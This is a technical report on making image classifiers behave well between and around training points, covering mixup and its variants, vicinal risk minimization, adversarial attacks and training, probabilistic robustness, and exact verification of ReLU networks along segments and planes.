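# Controlling a classifier over whole regions of input space: mixup, line certificates and their region-wide alternatives

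## What it means to constrain a classifier away from its training points

A classifier is a function that takes a list of d numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so d = 3,072 and each image is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of images of this size, has 50,000 labelled training points in ten classes. A neural network computes a score for each class on any input and returns the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network until its answers are right at the training points. The network also classifies every other point in the space, but training determines those answers only indirectly.

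Several methods try to control the classifier around and between the training points, as well as at the points themselves. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images. Other methods train on noisy copies of each image, or on copies altered by the most damaging small change an algorithm can find. Still others prove facts about a network's output over a whole set of inputs. These methods cover very different parts of the input space, and they differ as much in how firm their results are.

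### Training at points and training around them

Training starts from a loss ℓ, a number that is small when the prediction f(x) agrees with the label y and large when it does not. Ideally one would minimize the expected risk, the average loss over the distribution from which future inputs come. Nobody knows that distribution, so ordinary training minimizes the average over the n training examples:

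R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimization. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, point out that the formula evaluates f only at the n training points, and that a network with about as many parameters as training examples can minimize the empirical risk by memorizing the examples. They cite a CIFAR-10 network with a million parameters for 50,000 training images. Its outputs on all images outside the training set could change without affecting the empirical risk.

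Vicinal risk minimization replaces each training point by a distribution around it. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, worked the idea out in 2000. If Pᵢ is the distribution around xᵢ, the quantity to minimize becomes

R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) dPᵢ(x)

A natural choice for Pᵢ is a Gaussian cloud of width σ centred on xᵢ, which gives back the empirical risk when σ = 0. Another choice, which *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) attributes to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, is a uniform density over a ball around the point. For a linear function f(x) = w·x + b with squared error, the risk under Gaussian clouds is exactly the empirical risk plus σ²‖w‖². Spreading the points into clouds therefore penalizes steep functions, just as ridge regression does. For neural networks, the integral generally has no exact formula, so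 in practice one draws random points from the clouds and trains on those.

Chapelle and colleagues tested the method with linear classifiers on breast cancer data with 30 measurements per case. With 10 training cases, the error on new data was 11.3% for a hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, and 9.6% for vicinal training with cloud widths fitted to the local spacing of the data. With 80 cases, the errors were 5.4% and 3.7%. These results show that the clouds helped generalization, but they don't measure how the classifier behaves across any one cloud.

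Giving a whole cloud the label of its centre also assumes that the class stays the same throughout. Mixup drops this assumption by placing its extra points between pairs of training inputs and averaging their labels.

### Segments, hulls, balls and boxes

The geometry is easiest to picture in the plane, where d = 2. The segment between two points x and x′ is the set of points λx + (1−λ)x′, with λ running from 0 to 1. The convex hull of three points that don't lie on one line is the filled triangle with those points as corners. It contains every weighted average of the corners with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For more points, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A ball is the set of points within a fixed distance of a centre, which in the plane is a disc. A box lets each coordinate vary within its own interval, which in the plane gives a rectangle with sides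 parallel to the axes.

In this report, a region is a set with positive volume. In two dimensions volume is area, so the triangle, the disc and the rectangle are regions, but a line segment is not. In d dimensions, a convex hull is a region only if it has at least d + 1 corners that do not all lie in one hyperplane. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so a convex hull of them must have at least 3,073 corners to be a region.

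The shape of a ball depends on how distance is measured. Euclidean distance gives a round ball, but much of the literature uses the largest change in any single coordinate (the l∞ distance), which gives a box with equal sides. A common radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each of the 3,072 brightness values move up or down by about 3% of its range. Even when it lies entirely within the valid brightness range, such a box fills only about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of the space of all possible images. The useful quantity for comparison is therefore the share of a given region on which the classifier errs, rather than an absolute volume.

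### Which inputs, and how firm a result

The set of inputs a method addresses should be considered separately from the kind of result it gives for that set. The set may be the training points alone, the segments between them, a hull, a ball or a box. The result may be training pressure toward the desired behavior, a statistical estimate or a proof.

Training pressure means that errors in the set raise the training loss. The network will probably do better there, but the method supports no claim about any particular input that was not checked. A statistical estimate comes from drawing inputs at random from the set and counting errors. If 1,000 independent draws produce no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the misclassified share is below about 0.3%. The confidence level is necessary because, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes, no finite number of samples can verify a cap on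 that share with certainty.

A proof covers every input in the set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) compares this with software testing, where a test checks one input and verification covers all admissible ones. Researchers most often verify local robustness: the network must assign the correct class to every input within a distance ε of a given image. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Some sound verifiers are incomplete, which means that they may return "unknown". Interval bounds, which compute a range of possible values for each neuron layer by layer, are sound but incomplete, and they take little compute. A complete verifier always proves or disproves the property given enough time, but for networks with the common ReLU activation the problem is NP-complete, and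 the running time can grow exponentially.

A certificate can be a proof or a statistical guarantee with a stated confidence. Certifying a segment and training on random noise are not interchangeable. The certificate guarantees something about the classifier, but only on a set with no volume, while the training samples points from a whole ball without guaranteeing how the classifier behaves there.

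### Every point, or all but a small share

A worst-case constraint requires the classifier to assign the specified class to every input in a region. A volume constraint allows exceptions if they make up no more than a stated fraction of the region.

Suppose a classifier's prediction changes across a straight line that cuts through a disc around a training point, and the line's distance from the centre is 95% of the radius. The region beyond the line holds about 0.7% of the disc's area, so the classifier satisfies a volume constraint with a tolerance of 1% but fails the worst-case constraint.

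The difference between being right on all of a ball and being right on 99% of it grows with the dimension. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat cut through its centre, so a cut that removes 1% of the volume can pass much nearer the centre. Its distance from the centre is 93% of the radius in two dimensions but about 4% in 3,072 dimensions. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of the ball around an image even when its boundary runs that close to the image.

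Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, used the same geometry to argue for volume constraints. They analysed two classes of inputs with Gaussian distributions and asked how much requiring robustness on a Euclidean ball raises a linear classifier's error above the best achievable on unmodified inputs. The extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed tolerance above zero, but does not shrink when the tolerance is exactly zero. In this model a volume constraint adds little error in high dimensions, which is attractive if inputs vary at random. But it also rules out very little, which is a weakness if an opponent chooses the input.

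A volume constraint also requires a probability distribution over the region. *Get Global Guarantees* uses the uniform distribution, so the error rate is the fraction of the volume that is misclassified. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives a more general definition that allows any distribution confined to the ball. The choice of distribution changes the result. If most of the probability is near the centre of the disc above, the sliver at the rim has a probability of much less than 0.7%.

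A classifier with an extremely small error rate can still misclassify points that a search will find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum essay, recounts an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues with two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one class on each. They trained a network on a million points, and it made no errors on 10 million random ones. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so some points on the spheres were misclassified.

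### Adversarial examples and the search for them

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an input x that the classifier assigns to its correct class c. It is a valid input z that lies within distance ε of x and receives a class other than c. For small ε, the two images usually look the same to a person. One such z is enough to show that the classifier violates the worst-case constraint on the ball of radius ε around x.

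The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), looks for one in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each brightness value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and then moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

In one of the paper's experiments, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper attributes this to networks behaving too much like linear functions. Suppose a score depends equally strongly on all 3,072 values. If each value changes by one unit and every change pushes the score the same way, the changes add up to 3,072 units. Changes with random signs mostly cancel and typically leave about 55, so random noise of the same size per pixel is a poor substitute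 for an attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the ball, moves the point back to the nearest place inside it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied how reliable this search is. For each of five images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball. The losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no outliers, although the end points lay far apart. The loss dipped in the middle of the segment between two end points, but it stayed considerably higher than at a random point of the ball. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better than PGD, but said that their experiments do not exclude isolated points with a much higher loss.

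PGD can also fail because the computed gradient is zero. Croce and Hein examined a defended CIFAR-10 network whose scores were so extreme that the gradient came out as zero in almost every coordinate, which left PGD with no direction to follow and made the network look robust. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, made the attack much more effective. Their AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. They applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models.

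Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Attacks of this kind can't be more than that, because failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the share of test images whose balls satisfy the worst-case constraint.

Adversarial training runs the search during training. Mądry and colleagues write its aim as

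min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters and S for the set of permitted changes. For each batch of images the trainer uses PGD to find a high-loss point in every ball, then updates θ to reduce the loss at those points. If the inner search were exact and the final loss close to zero, hardly any adversarial examples would remain. PGD is only an approximation, so adversarial training delivers training pressure on the ball, aimed at its worst points. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried.

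The quality of the inner search can determine how robust the trained network is. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) compared versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the network classified 93.75% of unmodified test images correctly and 0.00% under PGD. Training on FGSM examples gave 87.16% and 0.01%, so the network had learned to withstand almost nothing beyond the one-step attack. Training on PGD examples gave 82.00% and 45.80%. One-step training does not always fail this way, since a network that Robey and colleagues trained with FGSM still scored 43.50% under PGD.

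Robey and colleagues also measured both kinds of constraint on the same CIFAR-10 networks, for boxes of radius 8/255 under the uniform distribution. The middle column below gives the share of test images for which the network correctly classifies at least 99% of the box, estimated from random draws. Their own method, in the last row, trains on the randomly drawn points in the box that have the highest losses.

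| Training | Unmodified images | Right on at least 99% of the box | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

For at least 77.9% of the test images, the ordinarily trained network passes the volume constraint on the image's box, yet PGD finds an adversarial example inside that box. The method of Robey and colleagues does best on the volume constraint but worst under attack. PGD training lowers accuracy on unmodified images by about ten percentage points, but it is the only one of the three methods that meaningfully improves worst-case performance.

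## What mixup asks of a classifier along each segment

Mixup changes the examples that a network trains on and leaves the rest of the training procedure alone. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw two training examples at random, (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ). Each label is a list with one entry per class: 1 for the correct class, 0 for the others.
2. Draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 from the distribution Beta(α, α), whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1) · (1−λ)^(α−1).
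3. Form the mixed input x̃ = λxᵢ + (1−λ)xⱼ and the soft label ỹ = λyᵢ + (1−λ)yⱼ.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss −Σ_c ỹ_c log p_c(x̃), where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, and update the network to reduce it.

Suppose xᵢ shows a cat, xⱼ shows a dog and λ = 0.7. Each pixel value in the mixed image is then 70% of the cat's plus 30% of the dog's, and the soft label puts 0.7 on "cat" and 0.3 on "dog". Zhang and colleagues load one batch of images and mix it with a shuffled copy of itself, so mixup adds very little computation. They also tried mixing only images of the same class, but this did not improve accuracy as much as mixup did.

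### Where the samples fall

The parameter α controls where the samples fall along each segment. The mean of λ is always 1/2 and its variance is 1/(8α + 4), so a larger α concentrates the samples around the midpoint.

| α | λ within 0.1 of an endpoint | λ within 0.1 of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 32 | almost 0% | 89% |
| 1024 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

As α approaches zero, all samples move to the endpoints and mixup becomes ordinary training. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that values of α between 0.1 and 0.4 helped, while large values led to underfitting. With α = 0.2 and 200 passes through the data, mixup reduced the error of a ResNet-50 from 23.6% to 22.1%. For CIFAR-10 they used α = 1, which spreads the samples evenly along the segment, and mixup reduced the error of a ResNet-18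 from 5.6% to 4.2%.

Mixup samples even the segments sparsely. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, and 200 passes produce 10 million mixed images, fewer than one for every hundred segments. Mixup therefore encourages the intended behavior along the segments without guaranteeing it. Zhang and colleagues evaluated two CIFAR-10 networks at points between randomly chosen training images and counted a miss whenever the predicted class belonged to neither endpoint. The network trained with mixup had fewer misses than the ordinary one, and its output changed less steeply.

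### The prediction with the lowest loss

Take a segment from an input of class a to an input of class b, and a point on it that no other segment passes through. Every mixed sample at that point carries the same soft label, with λ on class a and 1−λ on class b. The loss there is

−λ log p_a − (1−λ) log p_b

Probability on any third class only raises this loss, so the best prediction has p_b = 1 − p_a. Setting the derivative with respect to p_a to zero gives λ/p_a = (1−λ)/(1−p_a), so p_a = λ and the prediction equals the soft label. This is the only minimum because the loss is strictly convex. If both endpoints belong to the same class, the best prediction gives that class probability 1 along the whole segment.

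This is stricter than requiring the right class. At λ = 0.7, a network that gives class a a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible at that point. A network that gives it 0.99 also predicts class a, but its loss is 1.39. Mixup penalizes confident predictions at points between classes. It also places the change of class at the midpoint of the segment, regardless of where the real boundary between cats and dogs lies.

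Where several segments pass through or near the same point, their soft labels may disagree. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, derived the best prediction for this general case. For a small ball of radius ε around a point x, the probability of class i is

h_i(x) = (ξ_ii + 2 Σ_{j≠i} ξ_ij) / Σ_q (ξ_qq + 2 Σ_{j≠q} ξ_qj)

Here ξ_ii is the probability that a random draw mixes two inputs of class i and lands in the ball. For two different classes, ξ_ij is the corresponding probability with each draw counted in proportion to its λ, the weight on class i. The fraction is the average soft label of all mixed samples that land in the ball. The mixup-optimal classifier is the limit of this fraction as ε shrinks to zero, and no continuous function achieves a lower mixup loss. If no segment comes within ε of x, the numerator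 and denominator are both zero and the fraction is undefined.

The best prediction at a point can depend heavily on which segments pass through it. Suppose class 1 consists of the points (0, 1) and (0, −1), and class 2 of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The segment within class 1 and the segment within class 2 cross at the origin, where the best prediction is 1/2 for each class. At every other point on the vertical segment, even arbitrarily close to the origin, the best prediction is class 1 with probability 1. The mixup-optimal classifier therefore jumps at the origin. Ordinary training on the same four points never requires a jump, because it does not constrain the classifier between them.

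### When mixup fails to fit the original data

Chidambaram and colleagues used the formula to build a case in which mixup leads a network to misclassify its training data. Three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. The outer two belong to class A and the middle one to class B. Of the nine equally likely ordered pairs, only (1, 1) always lands on the middle point, with label B. The pairs (0, 2) and (2, 0) have label A, and for large α they almost always land close to the middle point. They outnumber the B samples there by two to one, so the average soft label around the middle point approaches 2/3 for class A.

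A small ReLU network with 512 hidden units behaved accordingly. It gave these probabilities for class A:

| α | At 0 (class A) | At 1 (class B) | At 2 (class A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

With α = 32 or more, the network gets the middle point wrong. A discontinuous function could still fit that point, because a draw from (0, 2) has zero probability of landing exactly on 1. But a ReLU network is continuous, and if it can't change quickly enough, it averages over the neighbourhood. On a line of ten points with alternating classes, mixup failed even at α = 1, although ordinary training didn't fit those points perfectly either.

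The failure occurs only when data points of one class lie on, or very near, a segment with an endpoint in another class. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that without such alignment, the mixup-optimal classifier fits every original point and is continuous there. They then trained a ResNet-18 with mixup on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Even with α = 1024, final accuracy on the original training images was within 1% of that from ordinary training.

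That result is surprising, because at α = 1024 the network trains almost entirely on midpoints. On average, each pass through the data includes one unmixed example. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the midpoints at least contain the necessary information, since the pairwise midpoints of six or more points drawn from a distribution with a density determine the original points with probability 1. They don't claim that this explains why gradient descent recovers the right classes. Still, the experiment is good evidence that training on one part of a segment can influence a network elsewhere on the segment, in this case at the ends.

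Mixup can also move the boundary between the classes. On "two moons", a set of points on two half-circles, ordinary training produced a boundary that separated the classes almost entirely by horizontal position. Mixup produced strongly curved boundaries that followed the half-circles more closely.

### Gradients and curvature near the data

The best argument that mixup also affects a network in the space around the segments comes from rewriting its loss. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) shows that mixup is exactly equivalent to ordinary training on altered data with added noise.

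The rewriting treats the endpoint with the larger weight as the original example. Let θ be that weight, so that θ lies between 1/2 and 1, and let θ̄ be its average. Each input then moves towards the mean x̄ of all inputs:

x̃ᵢ = x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄)

Each label moves towards the mean label in the same way as its image moves towards the mean image. For α = 1, θ̄ is 0.75, so both move a quarter of the way. Random noise δᵢ with average zero makes up the difference between this shrunken input and the mixed input that the network receives, and matching noise perturbs the label. The result is exact up to this point.

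The next step is an approximation. Carratino and colleagues replace the loss around each shrunken example by its second-order Taylor expansion, which keeps the terms up to squares of the noise. The first-order terms vanish because the noise averages to zero. For two classes and a single score f, where pᵢ is the predicted probability at x̃ᵢ, one of the remaining terms is the average over all examples of

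½ · pᵢ(1−pᵢ) · (∇f(x̃ᵢ) − Jᵢ) Σᵢ (∇f(x̃ᵢ) − Jᵢ)ᵀ

This is a penalty that pulls the gradient of the network's score towards Jᵢ, the suitably scaled slope of a linear fit to the data. Training with independent noise on the inputs would pull the gradient towards zero instead. For linear least-squares regression, mixup gives exactly the same model as ordinary training.

The matrix Σᵢ is the covariance of the noise, and it determines which directions count. For α = 1, it is

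Σᵢ = (1/48)(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ + (1/12)Σ

where Σ is the covariance of the whole training set. Directions in which the images vary a great deal therefore get a large weight. In a direction in which they barely vary, the gradient can be steep at almost no cost. The penalty also fades when pᵢ is close to 0 or 1. Carratino and colleagues point out that the shrunken labels discourage such confident predictions and so keep the penalty active.

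A second term multiplies the second derivatives of f, weighted by Σᵢ, by half the difference between pᵢ and the shrunken label. Depending on the sign of that difference, the term can favour bending in either direction, so it doesn't penalize curvature uniformly. Another term depends only on the predictions. Linjun Zhang and colleagues derived a related regularizer at about the same time and, as Chidambaram and colleagues note, connected it to adversarial robustness.

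A gradient describes how the network's output changes in every direction around a point. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 images vary in far more directions than any one segment covers, so if the network is smooth enough, controlling it on many segments also controls its gradient between them. Smoothness is necessary because the exact mixup loss depends only on the network's outputs on the segments. The shrunken point x̃ᵢ is an average of points on many segments and generally lies on none of them, so the network's gradient there enters the loss only through the Taylor expansion.

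The expansion requires f to be twice differentiable and the noise to be small. By the formula for Σᵢ, the typical length of the noise is about 32% of the typical distance between an image and the mean image at α = 1, and still about 22% at α = 0.2, so the noise isn't obviously small. ReLU networks also aren't twice differentiable. A ReLU network divides the input space into linear regions and computes a single affine function on each. Its second derivatives are zero inside each region and don't exist at the borders where the gradient changes.

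Carratino and colleagues tested the approximation by training LeNet, a small image network, directly on the approximate loss. They left out the curvature term because it made training unstable. The training loss, test loss and test accuracy closely followed those of real mixup, which supports the approximation as an account of how mixup affects accuracy. They did not examine the network's outputs away from the segments, so we can't tell from this experiment how far mixup's influence extends there.

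Carratino and colleagues also used the exact part of the analysis to correct predictions at test time. Because mixup trains on shrunken inputs and labels, they shrink each test image in the same way and rescale the output. On ImageNet with α = 0.5, accuracy rose only from 77.66% to 77.80%, but the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 7.1% to 2.8%. On artificially corrupted images, the correction made almost all measures worse.

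### Mixed points that look like real examples

Averaging the labels assumes that a mixed input is not a valid example of some other class. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, give an MNIST example where this fails. An even mix of a "1" and a "5" can look like an "8", yet its soft label puts half the weight on "1" and half on "5". They call this manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid inputs, each of which has one correct class. If a mix of two classes lands in that set, its soft label must be wrong, because it spreads its weight over two classes.

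Guo and colleagues argue that such conflicts cause underfitting. In their experiments, mixup with its default α did worse than ordinary training on four of eight benchmarks. Error rose from 28.47% to 29.39% on CIFAR-100 with a fifth of the training data, from 53.00% to 54.89% on ImageNet at reduced resolution, and from 0.52% to 0.57% on MNIST, or five more errors on 10,000 test images.

Chidambaram and colleagues dispute that label conflicts explain the losses at high α on MNIST and CIFAR. They generated mixed images with α = 1024 and measured the Euclidean distance from each to the nearest image of a third class. The smallest distance was 11.4 on MNIST and 17.7 on CIFAR-10, which they consider more than large enough for a deep network to fit both images. Distances to test images were larger still. Together with the near-perfect fit to the original training images, this is strong evidence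 against direct collisions with training data. It is weaker evidence against mixed images that a person would read as another digit, since two images of an "8" can lie far apart in pixel space.

Exact collisions are also unlikely in three or more dimensions, where two segments with four different endpoints generally miss each other. Conflicts are common on a line, because every point between the smallest and largest inputs lies on some segment. Intrusion should therefore do the most harm in low-dimensional or strongly aligned data, and on natural images a large α may hurt accuracy for other reasons.

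### AdaMixUp, Local Mixup and k-mixup

Guo and colleagues' remedy, AdaMixUp, learns which mixing weights are safe. For each pair of images, one network outputs an interval from which to draw the weight. A second network learns to distinguish mixed images from real ones, and training pushes the intervals towards mixtures that this network can recognize as mixed. The classifier trains on both the original images and these mixtures.

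On CIFAR-10, the error was 5.53% with ordinary training, 4.24% with mixup and 3.52% with AdaMixUp. On CIFAR-100, AdaMixUp reduced mixup's error only slightly, from 21.14% to 20.97%. Without the network that detects intrusion, AdaMixUp's error was 3.83% on CIFAR-10 and 24.75% on CIFAR-100, so the network matters on CIFAR-100.

The learned intervals were very short, averaging 0.029 in width on CIFAR-10 and 0.010 on MNIST, so AdaMixUp trains on only about 1% to 3% of a typical segment. The average interval on MNIST began at 0.497, almost exactly at the midpoint, where the mix of "1" and "5" in Guo and colleagues' own example also lies. Averages can hide differences between pairs, but these numbers give little support to the idea that the method works by avoiding the middle of the segment.

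Local Mixup, from Baena, Drumetz and Gripon's *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022), uses distance instead of a learned rule. It multiplies the loss for each pair by a weight that decreases with the distance between the two inputs. The weight can fall off gradually or drop to zero beyond a threshold. A threshold of zero gives ordinary training, and a very large one gives mixup.

Baena and colleagues motivate their method in one dimension, where many segments cover the same point. If every segment crossing a point counts equally, the best prediction there is the average of the segments' soft labels at that point. With λ uniform, however, the formula of Chidambaram and colleagues would give shorter segments more weight, because their samples lie closer together. Under either weighting, distant pairs blur the prediction. Baena and colleagues prove that, in an idealized periodic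 setting, the best prediction approaches the overall average label everywhere as mixup includes increasingly distant neighbours.

Removing long segments clearly helped on two intertwined spirals, a two-dimensional problem in which segments often cut across the wrong class. On image benchmarks the differences were small:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Mixup | Local Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.98% | 4.13% | 4.03% |
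| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 6.20% | 6.36% | 5.97% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.01% | 8.31% | 8.20% |

Baena and colleagues chose the distance parameter that gave the lowest test error, which favours their method. The image results in the table come from the gradual weighting. When they removed long segments entirely, they could not improve on mixup, and sometimes not even on ordinary training. They suggest that some long segments are useful regularizers even if a few cause intrusion.

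Greenewald, Gu and colleagues (2021) argue in *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport* that short segments alone are not enough. Near neighbours mostly share a class, so a network trained only on segments between them gets few soft labels in the gaps between classes. In their CIFAR-10 test, mixing each image with one of its 16 nearest neighbours gave accuracy 0.09 percentage points lower than standard mixup.

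The k-mixup method draws two batches of k examples and pairs them to minimize the total squared distance between partners. It then mixes each pair as usual. Setting k = 1 gives standard mixup. Most partners lie close together, but some pairs must still join different clusters. Suppose the data form two equally large, well-separated clusters and k = 32. Random pairing would produce about 16 pairs across the gap. The optimal pairing produces only as many as the difference between the two batches' counts from one cluster, which is about three on average. When k is large, these pairs tend to connect the facing edges of the clusters.

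Greenewald and colleagues prove that, for large enough k, any chosen fraction of the mixed samples below 100% will stay close to the data manifold with high probability. The bound is tight only for large k, but k = 16 beat standard mixup in nearly all of their image experiments. After tuning α for both methods, they report that k-mixup improves on mixup by about as much as mixup improves on ordinary training, or more. On CIFAR-10 with k = 32, the pairing added about one second to each pass through the data. Manifold Mixup instead interpolates the activations in a network's hidden layers, and k-mixup can pair examples there too.

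## Proving what a classifier does along a segment

Mixup only encourages the intended behaviour along a segment, but for a ReLU network an algorithm can determine what the classifier does at every point on it. The segment passes through finitely many of the network's linear regions, and the network is affine on each, so every class score changes at a constant rate between neighbouring breakpoints, the points where the segment crosses from one region into the next.

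Suppose class a has the highest score at two neighbouring breakpoints. Its lead over any other class is an affine function of the position between them, and an affine function that is positive at both ends of an interval is positive throughout. Class a therefore has the highest score everywhere on that piece, so checking a finite list of breakpoints also proves what the classifier does at the inputs between them.

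### ExactLine, layer by layer

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm called ExactLine that finds the breakpoints. Write the points of the segment as x + t(x′ − x), with t running from 0 to 1. The algorithm starts with the whole segment as one piece and takes the layers in order:

1. A fully connected or convolutional layer is affine, so it turns each straight piece into another straight piece. The algorithm applies the layer to the endpoints and adds no breakpoints.
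2. A ReLU unit passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one by zero, so its behaviour changes where its input crosses zero. If the input is a at one end of a piece and b at the other, with opposite signs, the crossing lies at the fraction a/(a − b) of the way along. The algorithm cuts the piece there, and does the same for every other unit in the layer.
3. It applies the ReLU layer to the endpoints of the new pieces and hands them to the next layer, which may cut them again.

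Affine maps preserve ratios along a line, so a cut one third of the way along a piece in a deep layer lies one third of the way along the corresponding piece of the input segment.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network that takes a person's age and income, in thousands of dollars, and returns a loan-approval score and a premium. Before the ReLU, its two units compute

a₁ = −1.7 · age + income + 3

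a₂ = 2 · age − 1.3 · income + 3

Take the segment from a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 to a 30-year-old who earns $50,000. The first unit goes from −1 to 2 and crosses zero at t = 1/3. The second goes from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at t = 2/3. These two cuts give three pieces:

| t | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 1/3 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2/3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
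| 1 | (2, −2) | (2, 0) |

We can add a second layer with one ReLU unit, whose input is the first output minus the second. At the four points in the table, this difference is −4, −2, 1 and 2. It crosses zero only on the middle piece, two thirds of the way along, so the new breakpoint is at t = 5/9. If the two outputs were scores for two classes, the prediction would change at that point.

Sampling can miss such changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They varied the distance of an oncoming aircraft along a line. ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a longer stretch of "weak left", and none of the sample points in their comparison fell within it.

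A ReLU layer with d units can cut each piece in at most d places, so the number of pieces after l layers grows at most in proportion to d^l. The actual numbers are far smaller because most units keep the same sign along the whole segment. On segments from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image, three networks averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces, excluding outliers. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It took over an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of max-pooling layers, which return the largest value in a group and add a breakpoint whenever a different value becomes the largest.

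The implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, which can shift a breakpoint slightly. Its proofs therefore hold only up to rounding error, which Sotoudeh and Thakur consider unlikely to matter in practice.

"Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks" also uses ExactLine to test the idea that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions. If a network were linear around an image, the segment from the image to its FGSM example would stay inside one linear region, but it crossed many, typically more than a segment of equal length in a random direction. The gradient along the segment differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average. This is strong evidence against the strict form of the explanation, although the FGSM step still changed the predicted class of the images tested. Networks trained adversarially with PGD, or with DiffAI,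 which trains on provable bounds, had up to five times fewer linear regions for the same change in input.

### From a line to a plane

The computation stays small only because a segment has one dimension. Suppose 100 units in a single layer change sign somewhere on the input set. They cut a segment into at most 101 pieces. On a plane, each unit changes sign along a line, and 100 lines can cut a polygon into 5,051 pieces. In three dimensions the maximum is 166,751. In 100 or more dimensions, all 2^100 (about 10³⁰) combinations of signs can occur. Every further layer can cut the pieces again. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, report that the worst-case computation for a network of L layers with up to N neurons each grows like (2^N)^L for a region and (N²)^L for a segment.

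*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) extends ExactLine from line segments to flat two-dimensional input sets, and *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) turns the extension into a general tool. The algorithm stores each piece as a polygon with a list of corners. If a ReLU unit's input is positive at some corners and negative at others, the algorithm cuts the polygon in two along the line where the input is zero and adds new corners where that line meets the edges. It repeats this in each layer until no unit has both positive and negative inputs at the corners of the same polygon. After the last layer, checking a polygon's corners is enough to prove that one class wins on the whole polygon.

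One example network from 2019 has three inputs and four hidden units. On a 3-by-3 square, three of the four units change sign, and their zero lines divide the square into six polygons. The worst-case running time is exponential, but Sotoudeh and Thakur did not encounter this in their experiments. They drew exact decision boundaries for the aircraft network in seconds. Their map shows a band of intruder positions, behind and to the left of the aircraft, where the network advises a weak left turn towards the intruder.

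SyReNN accepts only one- and two-dimensional input sets. Among CIFAR-10 images, a polygon has zero volume just as a segment does.

### Why choose a line in latent space

The images on a segment between two photographs are cross-fades of the two. The midpoint between a face and its mirror image is a double exposure, the same image mixup would produce with λ = 1/2. A proof about such images is of little use for understanding how a classifier behaves as a head turns.

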